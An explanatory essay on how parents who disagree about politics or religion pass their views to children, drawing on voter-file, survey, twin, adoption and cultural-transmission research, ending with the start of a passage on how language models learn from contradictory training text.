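| Election | Democrat with an independent | Democrat with a Republican | Republican with an independent | Republican with a Democrat |
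|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 primary | −13 | −4 | −17 | −12 |
| 2012 general | −7 | −3 | −12 | −10 |
| 2014 primary | −14 | −6 | −15 | −8 |
| 2014 general | −8 | −3 | −11 | −9 |

Partisans in mixed marriages voted less, as cross-pressure theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a larger drop for people married to a supporter of the opposing party than for those married to an independent, because an opponent creates more conflict. In all eight comparisons, voting dropped more among people married to an independent. Low interest in politics at home explains this better than couples avoiding conflict.

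People who care less about politics may also be more willing to marry someone from outside their party. Hersh and Ghitza suspect that this is only part of the explanation, because the gap in turnout varied with primary rules. In the 2014 primaries, Democrats married to independents were 18 points less likely to vote than Democrats married to Democrats in states where independents couldn't vote in party primaries, but only 8 points less likely in states with open primaries. In the general election, where either spouse could vote, the gap was similar in both kinds of state. This suggests that people vote less when their spouse can't go with them, or that campaigns concentrate on homes with two eligible voters. Neither explanation has much to do with avoiding an argument, and Hersh and Ghitza warn against drawing causal conclusions from their figures.

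Foos and de Rooij (2017), in *All in the Family*, tested the idea with an experiment in Britain. They chose one registered voter in each household and randomly assigned some of these voters to receive campaign contact. They checked public records to see whether the contact also affected turnout among the other people in the household. They reasoned that if people avoid conflict, a campaign's effect should spread less in mixed households than in households where everyone supports the same party, but if people in mixed households argue openly, it should spread there at least as much.

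The effect of the contact spread more in mixed households, which is evidence against the idea that people who disagree stay silent about politics. The experiment randomly assigned the contact but not who lived together, so mixed households may have differed from the others in other ways. It also measured whether adults voted, and a father could easily provoke his wife into voting without teaching their son anything about his own party.

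There is little direct evidence on whether parents who disagree pass on less because they talk less about politics. In Iyengar and colleagues' 2015 survey, parent and child shared a party in 63.3% of pairs when the parents almost never discussed politics with each other, and in 81.2% when they did so every day. In 1965, the rate was 60.6% for couples who never talked about politics and 70.5% for those who did. Transmission was therefore higher where parents talked more, but this can explain the losses in mixed homes only if disagreement also reduces talk. Among the 2015 couples, those who discussed politics more tended to be closer in party, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

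Parents who support different parties may still talk about politics, but with less feeling. The same survey asked couples to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Spouses who shared a party rated their own candidate 59 points higher than the other party's, on average. In Democrat-Republican couples, the gap was more than 30 points smaller. The survey included only about thirty such couples, and they may have held milder views before they met. Whatever the cause, their children would grow up with less sense that they should be loyal to a party.

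The evidence is stronger for religion. In *Parents' Religious Heterogamy and Children's Well-Being*, Petts and Knoester studied 890 American couples in their first marriage who had a child aged 5 to 17 in 1987–88. They scored religious attendance from 1 (once a year or less) to 4 (weekly or more). Couples in which only one spouse had a religion scored 1.10 lower than couples who shared a faith. Couples with different religions scored 0.33 lower, and couples from different Protestant branches scored 0.24 lower, though the last difference could be due to chance.

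Petts and Knoester used the attendance of whichever spouse went more often. The lower scores therefore mean that even the more observant parent went less often than the more observant parent in a same-faith home. They can't come from averaging a devout mother with a father who stays at home. Some of these parents were surely less devout to begin with, but the pattern is what one would expect if having a spouse of another faith, or none, discourages practice.

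Quarrelling seems to matter less than how often parents attend services. Petts and Knoester found that couples with one religious and one nonreligious spouse reported more marital conflict than same-faith couples, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while couples with two religions did not report reliably more. The questions covered topics such as money, housework, sex, in-laws and the children, but not religion. The study did not measure the children's own religion, but it did measure behaviour that churches often discourage. Children with one nonreligious parent had more than twice the odds of recent underage drinking. That difference disappeared after accounting for how often their parents attended services, and parents' conflict did not explain it.

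Silence about religion may also be temporary. Of the couples with two different religions, 27% shared one by the second interviews, about five years later. A child in such a family may spend her early years with parents who each keep their religion to themselves and her adolescence with parents who go to church together. Researchers who ask her at thirty what religion her parents were would probably classify her parents as sharing a religion.

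### Influence from outside the home

If children whose parents disagree take their positions from outside the home, they should move towards whatever is popular around them. Their choices should then vary more with time and place than those of children whose parents agree.

Several results described earlier fit this explanation. Dutch teenagers from mixed homes who chose neither parent's party often chose D66, which was popular with their age group. The extra losses in Protestant-Catholic homes were mostly to no religion, the position that has gained most among young Americans. The American high school seniors whose parents had influenced them least in 1965 changed their attitudes most in early adulthood.

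If parents' disagreement leaves a child less certain about politics or God, friends should influence her more. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* describes an experiment on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Young people who were less certain of their own preferences moved further towards a partner's choices, with correlations above .50 in two tests a year and a half apart. Uncertainty was slightly lower in older participants (a correlation of −.15 with age). But the experiment concerned money and time and did not compare homes, so it is still a guess that parents' disagreement makes children less certain about politics or God.

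Outside influence could also make agreeing parents look more effective than they are. A child of two Republicans in a Republican town hears the same message at home and at school, and the school might be the main reason the child becomes a Republican. Mixed couples are more common in politically divided places, where the surroundings don't favour one side so clearly. But Iyengar and colleagues found only a modest difference: 78.7% of couples agreed in zip codes one standard deviation below the average for political uniformity, and 84.4% in zip codes one standard deviation above it. Most agreeing couples therefore live in much the same kinds of places as mixed couples, so neighbourhood politics can explain only a small part of the difference between their children.

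Blending is also hard to distinguish from outside influence, because the average of two opposing parents' views is often close to the average in their society. Ojeda and Hatemi cite research by Boehnke and colleagues which found that parents pass on values more strongly when the family's values are far from their society's average, and weakly or not at all when they are close to it.

### Which process fits party, and which fits religion

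For party, the best direct evidence is for misreading. In 1988, children whose parents differed were much less accurate about their parents' politics, and better perception would have closed about half of the gap. Misreading explains less today, when nearly all children can name a partisan parent's party. Choosing between the parents can explain why many children follow one of them, but not why about a quarter of children from mixed homes register with neither parent's party. Outside influence in homes where politics matters little seems the most likely explanation for that quarter. It fits the turnout figures, where the drop is larger when one spouse is an independent, and it doesn't require parents to hide their views from each other. This is a judgement from adult behaviour and overall rates, because none of these studies recorded both what children believed about their parents and what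 the same children later chose.

For religion, reduced practice is the better explanation. Children can easily see whether a parent goes to church, so they are less likely to be mistaken about it. In McPhail's study, differences in parents' attendance accounted for the whole gap between children whose parents had different religions and children whose parents shared one. Petts and Knoester found that even the more observant parent in a mixed marriage went less often. Reduced practice would also explain why the children of a Protestant and a Catholic so often end up with no religion. If the parents respond to their disagreement by seldom going to either church, the child has two affiliations to choose from but little experience of practising either.

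## Whether disagreement itself causes the loss

Children from mixed homes mostly end up about where averaging would put them, so in much of the evidence there is no loss for disagreement to explain. The exceptions are mixed homes in the American voter files, Dutch homes split between Labour and the right, and American homes with a Protestant and a Catholic parent. In these homes, more children than expected hold neither parent's position.

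Contradiction may not be the cause of these shortfalls either. Parents who differ may have cared less about the subject before they met. Their children may inherit dispositions that lie between those of the two parents. Or couples who agree may live among people who agree with them, so that a school or congregation helps pass on their views. In any of these cases, mixed couples would pass on their views less often even if they never mentioned the subject.

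### Who marries across the line

A man who seldom votes and doesn't much care who wins has little reason to turn down a partner from the other party. If he marries her, their children may well drift away from both parties, but they might have done so no matter whom he married.

Americans are now much more likely to marry someone with the same party affiliation. In 1973, when researchers went back to the high-school seniors of 1965, 54.3% of those who had recently married matched their spouse, meaning that the two shared a party or were both independents. Iyengar and colleagues compared them with couples in the 2014 voter file whose younger spouse was 25 or 26, of whom 73.9% matched.

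Most of this agreement exists before couples share a home. Iyengar and colleagues studied couples who lived together in 2016 but had separate addresses in 2014. In 2014, 64.7% of these couples had matching party registrations, compared with 67.7% after they moved in together. If people paired off at random in a population of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, only 36% of couples would match. Some of the couples were probably already dating in 2014, so one partner may have converted the other by then.

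Marriage seems to add less, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2015 survey, spouses married longer were not reliably closer on party. But in the voter file, 72.1% of couples matched on party when the younger spouse was 25 or under, compared with 82.3% when the younger spouse was 45 or over. Mismatches were therefore over a third less common among the older couples, though Iyengar and colleagues treat the difference as modest. Spouses may have converged, or mixed couples may have divorced more often.

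In 1973, nearly half of young couples differed in party, including couples where only one spouse had a party. By 2014, only about a quarter did. When most people marry within their party, those who don't are more likely to care little about party. This is an inference, because registration records don't show how strongly people felt about party before they met their spouse. Hersh and Ghitza's finding that partisans in mixed marriages vote less is consistent with it, but they measured turnout after the wedding, so the marriage itself could have lowered turnout.

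The 2014 couples can't explain the transmission figures published so far, because few of their children were old enough to vote. Most parents in the voter files would have chosen each other by the late 1990s. If selection matters, the gap in transmission between homes where the parents agree and homes where they don't should widen again in the 2030s, when the 2014 couples' children start to register to vote.

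Sorting can't be the whole reason the gap has grown since 1965. If committed people had only moved into matching marriages and left the indifferent in mixed ones, a larger share of children in agreeing homes and a smaller share in mixed homes would copy a parent's party, but the overall share would stay the same. Instead, under the earlier model of copying or random choice, the share of all children choosing at random fell from about 45% in 1965 to about 28% in the recent voter files. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from interviews and the newer one from registrations, but a change of that size suggests that something else, such as clearer party labels, helped parents who agreed.

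### Inherited dispositions

People may inherit temperaments that incline them to one political side, though they don't inherit party membership itself. The children of parents who differ would then tend to fall between them, as with willingness to take risks.

Suppose that political temperament runs from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and is entirely genetic. Children's scores average the midpoint of their parents' scores, with a standard deviation of 10. Anyone below 40 becomes a Democrat, anyone above 60 a Republican, and everyone else an independent.

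| Parents' temperaments | Children's average | Democrat | Independent | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 70 and 70 | 70 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 30 and 70 | 50 | 16% | 68% | 16% |

The midpoint for each party is 42%, but only 16% of the children in the mixed home join each one, and the middle category grows. The parents in this example influence their children only through their genes, yet the pattern is the one we would expect if contradiction did harm. Inheritance, like compromise, can therefore produce a shortfall wherever a position lies between the parents' own. Real temperaments are only partly genetic, which would make the effect much smaller.

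Researchers usually estimate how much genes contribute by comparing identical with fraternal twins, a method that assumes the twins' parents are no more alike than strangers. But spouses who resemble each other tend to share some of the genes that matter for an attitude. Their fraternal twins then have more than half of those genes in common and are more similar to each other than the method assumes, so it wrongly attributes the extra similarity to the home. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* used German data to show that ignoring similarity between spouses may substantially understate the role of genes in education and overstate that of the shared home.

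*Not by Twins Alone* (Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by adding the twins' parents, siblings and spouses. The data covered about 30,000 American adults, who answered "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree" to 28 short items such as "school prayer". Spouses correlated at .647 on the 28 items combined but at .005 on extraversion, so people evidently did not choose partners like themselves in every respect. The model included the similarity between spouses and estimated separately what children get from their parents' genes and from their parents' attitudes through upbringing. *Transmission of Attitudes Toward Abortion and Gay Rights* (Eaves and Hatemi, 2008) had already used the same approach on those two issues.

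The table gives the share of differences between people that the model attributes to genes and to upbringing by their parents. The rest comes from siblings, other experiences and errors in answering.

| | Genes, men | Genes, women | Upbringing, men | Upbringing, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 13% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| School prayer | 70% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Abortion | 43% | 39% | 0% | 3% |
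| Gay rights | 51% | 44% | 0% | 6% |
| 28 items combined | 58% | 34% | 1% | 9% |

Upbringing accounted for no more than 11% of the variation in views on any single issue, and usually less than 5%, but it explained more of the variation in party than genes did.

Shares of variance make effects look smaller than they are. If mothers and fathers count equally and spouses' parties correlate at about .5, an upbringing share of 16% means that two parents each one standard deviation further right move a son about 0.46 standard deviations to the right. Even a 5% share would mean a shift of 0.26. Genes alone would make parents and children correlate at only about .1 on party, but the correlation in Filler and Jennings's families was between .45 and .50. Genetic blending is therefore a good candidate explanation for attitudes such as school prayer but a poor one for party.

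These estimates have two weaknesses. First, as noted earlier, parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Hatemi and colleagues addressed this only indirectly, by checking whether twins in general had more in common than ordinary siblings, and on most items they didn't. Second, the model adds the two parents' effects together, so it can't show whether a mother has more influence when the father agrees with her. The estimates do limit how much contradiction could matter, because conflicting messages can only damage what parents pass on through messages and example. On these figures, that is a good deal for party and very little for school prayer.

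A review quoted in Discover reports that long-term partners correlate at .65 to .71 on political ideology, and suggests that parents' main social influence on a child's ideology may be their choice of partner. If so, most of what makes the children of a conservative and a liberal moderate is already settled when their parents marry.

Adoption offers a more direct test, because adoptive parents pass on no genes. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of seven political attitudes, both parents had influenced their children genetically and in other ways, and this influence had lasted well beyond adolescence. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing for overall political orientation and egalitarianism.

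*Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting*, a Swedish study, comes closer to a case of opposing influences, although it concerns turnout and not party. It found that adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote, so an inherited disposition that opposed the home's influence did not weaken it. This is not evidence about two parents who contradict each other aloud, because an absent biological mother sends no message.

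### Shared surroundings

Parents who agree may pass on their party more often partly because the people around them share their politics, but at the level of zip codes this effect is small. About two-thirds of the people who formed couples between 2014 and 2016 found a partner in their own zip code, but even in the most evenly divided zip codes, nearly 80% of couples matched politically. Iyengar and colleagues report a modest effect of local uniformity on matching, which implies that agreeing couples live in zip codes only about a fifth of a standard deviation more uniform than those of mixed couples. Even on the generous assumption that a full standard deviation changed a child's chance of having neither parent's party by five points, surroundings would account for only about one point of the 15-point gap in the voter files.

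Zip codes, however, are a crude measure of who influences a child, because relatives, friends and church probably matter more than strangers a mile away. Two parents of the same party are also more likely to have relatives who agree. People may also choose partners from backgrounds like their own. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* used Norwegian records on more than 400,000 pairs of partners and in-laws, and found that partners matched mainly on environmental influences that each shared with their own siblings. If the same holds for politics, agreeing parents will often have grown up in similar families, and their child will hear similar views from both sets of grandparents.

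Shared background doesn't fully explain why spouses are politically similar, though. Hatemi and colleagues found that the similarity persisted among people with the same denomination, level of churchgoing, income or education. In a mixed home, grandparents with opposing influences are also part of the disagreement, so a study that controlled for their influence as background would remove some of what it was trying to measure.

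### Testing the accounts against the shortfalls

Supporters of these accounts can reasonably reply that each needs to explain only part of the loss, but the accounts differ in where they predict losses.

Genetic blending explains the American voter files poorly. It may make the child of a Democrat and a Republican an independent, but a child who lands between a Democrat and an independent will still match one parent. Only about three in ten mixed couples in the 2015 survey paired a Democrat with a Republican, so about four in five of their children would have to become independents for blending alone to leave a quarter of all children from mixed homes with neither parent's party. In the 2014 poll of registered voters, only 26% of people with one Democratic and one Republican parent were outside both parties. That poll relied on memory, but its figure would have to be far too low for blending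 alone to be the explanation.

Selection is a better explanation. Most mixed couples pair a partisan with an independent, and these are the couples in which partisans vote least. Their children may end up with neither parent's affiliation because neither parent cared enough to pass theirs on. Researchers could test this with registration records if someone published the children's parties separately for each kind of mixed couple.

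The Dutch results fit blending well. In the Labour homes, children left both parents' parties mainly when a centre party stood between the two. If indifferent parents were the main cause, homes split between the Christian Democrats and the VVD should show losses too, but children there stayed with their parents' parties as often as averaging predicts. One could reply that only couples split across the left-right divide need to be indifferent to politics, and the Dutch survey can't settle whether that is true.

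Blending doesn't explain the loss of religion in homes with a Protestant and a Catholic parent. If religiousness is partly genetic, two devout parents of different faiths should have devout children, whichever church the children choose. The extra "nones" must come from parents who practised less, which fits McPhail's results on attendance. It is still unclear whether disagreement caused the whole loss by making these parents practise less, or caused none of it because they were already lukewarm when they met.

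So any shortfall in what disagreeing parents pass on can be explained without the disagreement itself. The best evidence that disagreement can have an effect of its own comes from the experiments with young children, in which three- and four-year-olds largely ignored a panel of adults who disagreed about how many dots there were. The researchers decided who contradicted whom, so the result can't be due to people who care little about a subject choosing each other. How far it carries over to a mother and father over eighteen years is unknown. Selection seems to be the larger influence for party, and the question is still open for religion.

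### Comparisons that would isolate disagreement

Comparing siblings is one way to hold the couple constant. Suppose a Catholic mother and a Baptist father have children aged 17 and 5, and the father becomes a Catholic. The older child has grown up in a mixed home, while the younger will mostly grow up in one where the parents agree. The two children have the same parents and grandparents and, on average, the same inherited dispositions.

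The younger child should be more likely to become a Catholic even if disagreement does no harm, because both parents are now Catholic. A fair test therefore needs families that converted in each direction. If the parents' influences average, the older siblings' rates of being Catholic and of being Baptist should fall midway between those of younger siblings raised by two Catholics and those of younger siblings raised by two Baptists. If contradiction does harm, both rates should be lower than that, and more of the older siblings should have no religion.

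Petts and Knoester's follow-up interviews suggest that conversions are common enough to make this possible. But a father who converts may also become more devout, and siblings born twelve years apart grow up in different times. Researchers would need to compare these siblings with others of the same ages whose parents never converted, and to record how often each parent went to church before and after the conversion.

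Another way to account for the kind of person who marries outside her faith is to compare the children of identical twin sisters, only one of whom did so. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* explains that the children of an identical twin are as closely related to their aunt as to their own mother. The sisters have the same genes and had much the same upbringing, so if the children in the mixed home still fell below the midpoint, their mother's disposition would be an unlikely explanation. The fathers would still differ, so the study would also have to measure how devout each was before the wedding.

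Studying adoptive families could rule out the fathers' genes as an explanation too. If adopted children of parents who differ fell below the midpoint, inherited temperament couldn't be the cause. But adoption doesn't make the choice of partner random, so the parents' indifference could still explain the loss.

The number of suitable families limits all of these comparisons. The Norwegian study included 2,447 pairs of identical twins. If one twin in five married outside their own group and the twins chose independently, about 780 pairs would have one twin who did so and one who married within the group. Twins often choose alike, so the true number would be lower, and some of these twins would have no children.

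## What mixed homes do to a group over generations

If mixed homes pass on a religion less often than averaging predicts, the loss can build up over generations, because children who don't adopt the religion can't pass it on to their own children. How fast the group shrinks depends on how large the shortfall is and how many members marry outside the group.

The mathematics comes from population genetics. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began to model culture in 1973, partly in response to public claims that genes determine intelligence (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). They treated a belief or habit as something a child can get from a parent, like a gene, but also from other people.

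### The arithmetic of one generation

The basic model in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) needs four numbers. Let *p* be the share of adults who have some trait, such as being Catholic. Let *b*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₀ be the chances that a child acquires it when two parents, one parent or neither parent has it. If people pair off at random and all couples have the same number of children, the share in the next generation is

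*b*₂*p*² + 2*b*₁*p*(1 − *p*) + *b*₀(1 − *p*)².

Suppose half of adults have the trait, *b*₂ is 0.9 and *b*₀ is 0.1. Both partners have it in a quarter of couples, neither has it in another quarter, and the remaining half are mixed. If *b*₁ is 0.5, the midpoint, the share in the next generation is 0.225 + 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.50, so nothing changes. If *b*₁ is 0.4, the middle term drops to 0.20 and the share falls to 45%. It falls to 41% and 38% in the next two generations and eventually settles at about 29%, where children who acquire the trait without two parents who have it make up for the losses.

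The same result can be written for any pattern of marriage. If *H* is the share of couples who are mixed, the next share is

*b*₂*p* + *b*₀(1 − *p*) − *H* × (midpoint − *b*₁).

The loss caused by mixed marriage is therefore the share of mixed couples, *H*, times their shortfall below the midpoint. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The loss disappears if everyone marries within their own group, because *H* is then zero. It also disappears if mixed homes reach the midpoint, no matter how many there are.

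The second case can arise because two Catholics who marry out form two homes instead of one, even though each is much less likely to raise a Catholic. In the Pew figures from earlier, 62% of children of two Catholics became Catholic, compared with 32% of children of a Catholic and a "none" and 7% of children of two "nones". Suppose two Catholics and two "nones" form two couples, and each couple has 100 children. If like marries like, 69 of the 200 children become Catholic. If both couples are mixed, 64 do. The share of a Catholic parent's children who become Catholic falls by almost half, but the total number who become Catholic falls by only 7%.

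### Measured values

In *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) compared American biology students with their parents and friends, and concluded that families largely determine religion and politics. In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) report that both parents of 203 students gave answers, and that the average correlation between parent and child was .57 for religious questions and .32 for political ones.

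The 1982 study also bears on *b*₁. The review *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* reports that the mother's and father's effects were mostly additive, so two parents with the same trait had no influence beyond the sum of their separate effects. If so, mixed homes were close to the midpoint, and mixed marriage did little to change how common these traits were. But with 203 families, only some of them mixed on any question, the study could easily have missed a shortfall of five or ten points.

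Tamariz and colleagues repeated the study with Australian students about forty years later, but they averaged the mother's and father's answers, which removes any disagreement between them. They compared parents with friends instead. When both parents and friends scored high on environmentalism, 71% of students did too, compared with 38% when neither did. When only the parents or only the friends scored high, 53% of students did, close to the 55% midpoint between those two figures. So disagreement between parents and friends didn't measurably weaken their combined influence here either.

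### Parents who choose how hard to try

In this model, *b*₂ stays the same whatever the group's size. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2000), in *Beyond the Melting Pot*, argued that it should vary with size, because parents respond to their surroundings. Catholic parents can leave much of their child's religious education to the neighbours in a Catholic town, but have to do it themselves in a Baptist one.

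In their model, two parents who share a trait pass it on directly with chance *d*. If they fail, the child copies someone from the wider population, where a share *q* has the trait. The child's total chance of acquiring it is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

Suppose the parents raise *d* from 0.5 to 0.6, perhaps by paying for a church school. If their group is 10% of the population, the child's chance rises from 55% to 64%. If their group is 90%, it rises only from 95% to 96%. The same effort raises the chance nine times as much for the minority parents, so they should be willing to put in more effort.

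In the model, only couples who agree can raise *d* by trying harder, so people who want their children to share their faith have a reason to marry within it. Members of a small group would rarely meet such a partner by chance, so they have more reason to search through a congregation, a club or a matchmaker. Bisin and Verdier conclude that small groups generally survive rather than being absorbed into the majority.

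In their account, children who don't copy a parent copy the wider population, so weaker influence at home doesn't hurt every group. The table uses illustrative values of *d*, 0.8 when parents agree and 0.35 in mixed homes, where it is split equally between the parents. Each entry is the percentage of children who acquire the trait.

| Parents | Trait held by 10% of people | Trait held by 90% of people |
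|---|---|---|
| Both have it | 82 | 98 |
| Neither has it | 2 | 18 |
| Midpoint | 42 | 58 |
| One has it | 24 | 76 |

The minority falls 18 points below its midpoint, and the majority gains the same 18 points. Small groups therefore have good reason to worry about intermarriage even if mixed homes favour neither parent.

### An estimate for American religion

Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, fitted an extended version of this model to data from the American General Social Survey. They divided 13,790 married people in 23 states, interviewed between 1972 and 1996, into Protestants, Catholics, Jews and "Others". More than 70% of the Others had no religion.

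People seem to search for partners of their own faith. Catholics were only 4% of the sample in Tennessee, but 66% of them had a Catholic spouse. In Illinois, Jews were less than 2% of the sample, but 91% of them had a Jewish spouse. Some of these spouses may have converted when they married, which would make people look choosier than they were.

Bisin and colleagues also report what religion the children had. The midpoints below are calculated from their figures for couples who shared a religion.

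| Parents | Outcome | Midpoint | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant and Catholic | Protestant | 50% | 51% |
| | Catholic | 44% | 31% |
| | Other or none | 5% | 17% |
| Protestant and Other | Protestant | 62% | 71% |
| | Other or none | 34% | 19% |
| Catholic and Other | Catholic | 45% | 50% |
| | Other or none | 34% | 33% |

As in Pew's 2015 survey, more children of one Protestant and one Catholic parent ended up outside both religions than averaging predicts. The loss was on the Catholic side here, but mostly on the Protestant side in Pew's data. The groups are small, though. The decimals in the printed percentages fit a sample of just 86 such children, which would put the margin of error on the 31% at about ten points.

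Protestants married to Others passed on their religion more often than averaging predicts. By the arithmetic above, these marriages produced more Protestants than there would have been if Protestants had married only each other. In Pew's data, Protestants married to "nones" were barely above their midpoint. Having no religion may have become easier to pass on by the time of Pew's survey, or the difference may arise because the Others included people of other faiths.

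To explain these patterns, Bisin and colleagues estimated how much more parents value a child of their own religion than a child of another. They call this "intolerance", though it measures a preference about one's own children, not hostility to other people. The estimate was 153 for Catholics relative to having a Protestant child, and 125 for Protestants relative to having a Catholic child. For Jews it was above 500 whatever the alternative.

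A unit of intolerance is what it costs a couple whose group makes up half the population to raise their child's chance of keeping the religion by 12 percentage points. Bisin and colleagues suggest this cost is roughly $20,000 to $40,000, based on two hours a week with the child for ten years. At that rate, a Jewish couple would value having a Jewish child at $10–20 million.

### How far to trust the estimates

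Bisin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that figure. They had no data on how hard it is to find a partner or teach a child, so they assumed that the difficulty depends on a group's size but not on which group it is. If antisemitism kept Jews from marrying non-Jews, those who married another Jew would be giving up fewer alternatives, and the model would overestimate the strength of their preference. Some of the other estimates are too imprecise to be informative. For example, the estimated intolerance of Others toward having a Jewish child is 0.7, with a standard error of 173.

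They also considered whether small communities might contain only the most devout, because less committed members had moved away. Church attendance didn't support this. Protestants attended more often in states with more Protestants, and for the other groups community size made no reliable difference. Similar education is harder to rule out. Among both Protestants and Catholics, members of the group were more alike in education where there were fewer of them. People tend to marry partners with similar schooling, so some of the apparent preference for the same faith may be a preference for the same education.

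The estimates also only partly support the claim that minorities try harder. By these estimates, teaching children a religion is much harder where few people share it, so the estimated effort of Protestant and Catholic couples rises with their share of a state's population until that share reaches about 75%, then falls. A Catholic couple would therefore try harder in a state that is 60% Catholic than in one that is 10% Catholic, the opposite of the simple prediction. Jewish couples pass on their religion directly about 90% of the time while they are a small minority, but one group is not enough to tell whether its size is the reason.

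The model is least accurate for mixed homes. It predicts that 52% of children with one Protestant parent and one Other parent will be Protestant, but 71% are. For children with one Catholic parent and one Other parent, it predicts that 34% will be Catholic, and the actual figure is 50%. The model assumes that both parents in a mixed home have equal direct influence, but in these homes the religious parent seems to have had more.

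These errors matter when Bisin and colleagues run the model forward. Starting from the populations of California and Texas, the model ends with about 90% Protestants and 10% Others. Starting from those of Illinois and New York, it ends with everyone Jewish. Catholics disappear in all four states. This takes up to 45 generations, or more than a thousand years. Bisin and colleagues say the simulations illustrate their estimates and are not forecasts. When they treated black and white Protestants as separate groups, the all-Jewish outcome disappeared, but a small change to one estimate brought it back.

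With marriage and transmission rates held constant, simulations using the same data lead to 66% Protestants, 24% Catholics, 10% Others and no Jews. Neither result is believable as a forecast, but the difference between them shows how much the outcome depends on whether people change their behaviour as their group shrinks. Sociologists made a similar mistake in the 1960s when they saw Orthodox Jewish neighbourhoods changing and predicted that Orthodox Jews would soon assimilate, which by the 1970s they clearly had not.

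### Does intermarriage shrink a religion?

At recent American rates, the direct effect on large religions is small. About 7% of the people in Pew's 2015 survey grew up with one Protestant and one Catholic parent. In these homes, Protestants were 10 points below their midpoint and Catholics were 3 points below theirs. Multiplying these gaps by 7% gives a loss of about 0.7% of the population for Protestants and 0.2% for Catholics. By comparison, nearly 8% of the people surveyed had two Catholic parents and are no longer Catholic.

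Some of the loss from mixed homes may come from parents who were already lukewarm about religion, but differences in fertility could add to the loss. In the General Social Survey data, couples who shared a religion had more children than mixed couples. Intermarriage can therefore leave a religion with fewer members even when each child in a mixed home is as likely to keep it as averaging predicts.

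Small religions are more vulnerable to intermarriage because almost no one joins them from outside. In the figures Bisin and colleagues used, 93% of children with two Jewish parents were Jewish, while children with no Jewish parent almost never were. If mixed couples have as many children as others, intermarriage reduces the number of Jews when those couples raise fewer than about 46% of their children as Jews, the midpoint of the two rates, and increases it when they raise more. If Jewish couples had 2.2 children on average and mixed couples 1.8, this break-even rate would rise to about 57%.

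Population counts are a poor substitute for this test. Estimates of the American Jewish population fell from 5.5 million to 5.2 million in about a decade, but a reader pointed out in a letter to The Forward (2003) that the drop was within the margin of error. The reader added that few intermarried couples were raising their children as Jews, which would put them below the break-even rate if it continued. Pew later reported slow growth in the Jewish population and rising intermarriage, but Klausner, in *Pew Study of American Jewry*, objected that Pew had summarized interview answers without explaining them. Intermarriage can rise while the population holds steady if enough children of mixed couples identify as Jews, and a headcount can't show whether they do.

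Intermarriage may matter more in Europe than in the United States. *Intermarriage and the demography of secularization* (Voas, 2003) used English baptism records to show how religion there became a choice. Before the Second World War, nearly everyone had their children baptised, usually in the Church of England. By the end of the war, parents could choose not to, and those who still did were mainly couples whose religions matched. Voas also found that affiliation now tends to disappear after marriage to someone from a different religious background, though less so in the United States.

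He suggests this may explain why affiliation falls fastest where there is most religious diversity. If people pair off at random in a country where one religion has 90% of the population and another has 10%, 18% of couples are mixed. With two religions of equal size, 50% are mixed, and with five, 80%. The same shortfall per mixed home would therefore reduce affiliation over four times as much in the country with five religions as in the one with a 90% majority.

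But real couples don't pair off at random. McPhail's *Religious Heterogamy and the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion* covered 37 countries and found that more than a quarter of married people were in religiously mixed marriages in 14 of them, while in eight others no more than a tenth were. Voas's *Religiously mixed marriages in England and Wales* used the 2011 census and found that mixed partnerships were not very common and, after allowing for the size and educational success of minority groups, were becoming less common. If that continues, intermarriage will explain less of any future decline there.

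In China, by contrast, mixed marriage may help religion grow. McPhail and Yang (2020) found from a 2007 survey, in *Religious Heterogamy and the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion in China*, that people with at least one religious parent were more religious than people with two nonreligious parents, despite an atheist education system and strict controls on religion. They conclude that mixed marriage makes the next generation less religious in the West but more religious in secular countries such as China.

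The findings may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Western studies usually compare mixed homes with homes where both parents share a religion, and find less religion in the mixed homes. McPhail and Yang compared homes with a religious parent to homes without one, and found more. Both findings would occur in any country where *b*₁ lies between *b*₀ and *b*₂.

Whether mixed marriage spreads religion depends instead on whether the share of children who become religious in mixed homes is above or below the midpoint between the shares in religious and nonreligious homes. Suppose that 80% of children with two religious parents become religious, 30% of those with one and 5% of those with none. If two religious and two nonreligious people marry within their own groups and each couple has 100 children, 85 of the 200 children become religious. If they form two mixed couples, only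 60 do, even though mixed homes produce six times as many religious children as nonreligious homes. McPhail and Yang's comparison is the relevant one if the religious parent would otherwise have stayed single. If that parent would otherwise have married another believer, their result can't show whether religion gained or lost.

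## What language models learn from texts that contradict each other

A language model learns from the text of millions of writers, who disagree even about plain facts. In pretraining, its main training stage, the model processes this text and assigns a probability at each point to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

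Suppose that 70 documents give a painter's birthplace as Lyon and 30 give it as Ghent, and that the documents are otherwise alike. If the model assigns Lyon the probability *q* and Ghent the rest, its average penalty per document is

−0.7 log₂ *q* − 0.3 log₂(1 − *q*).

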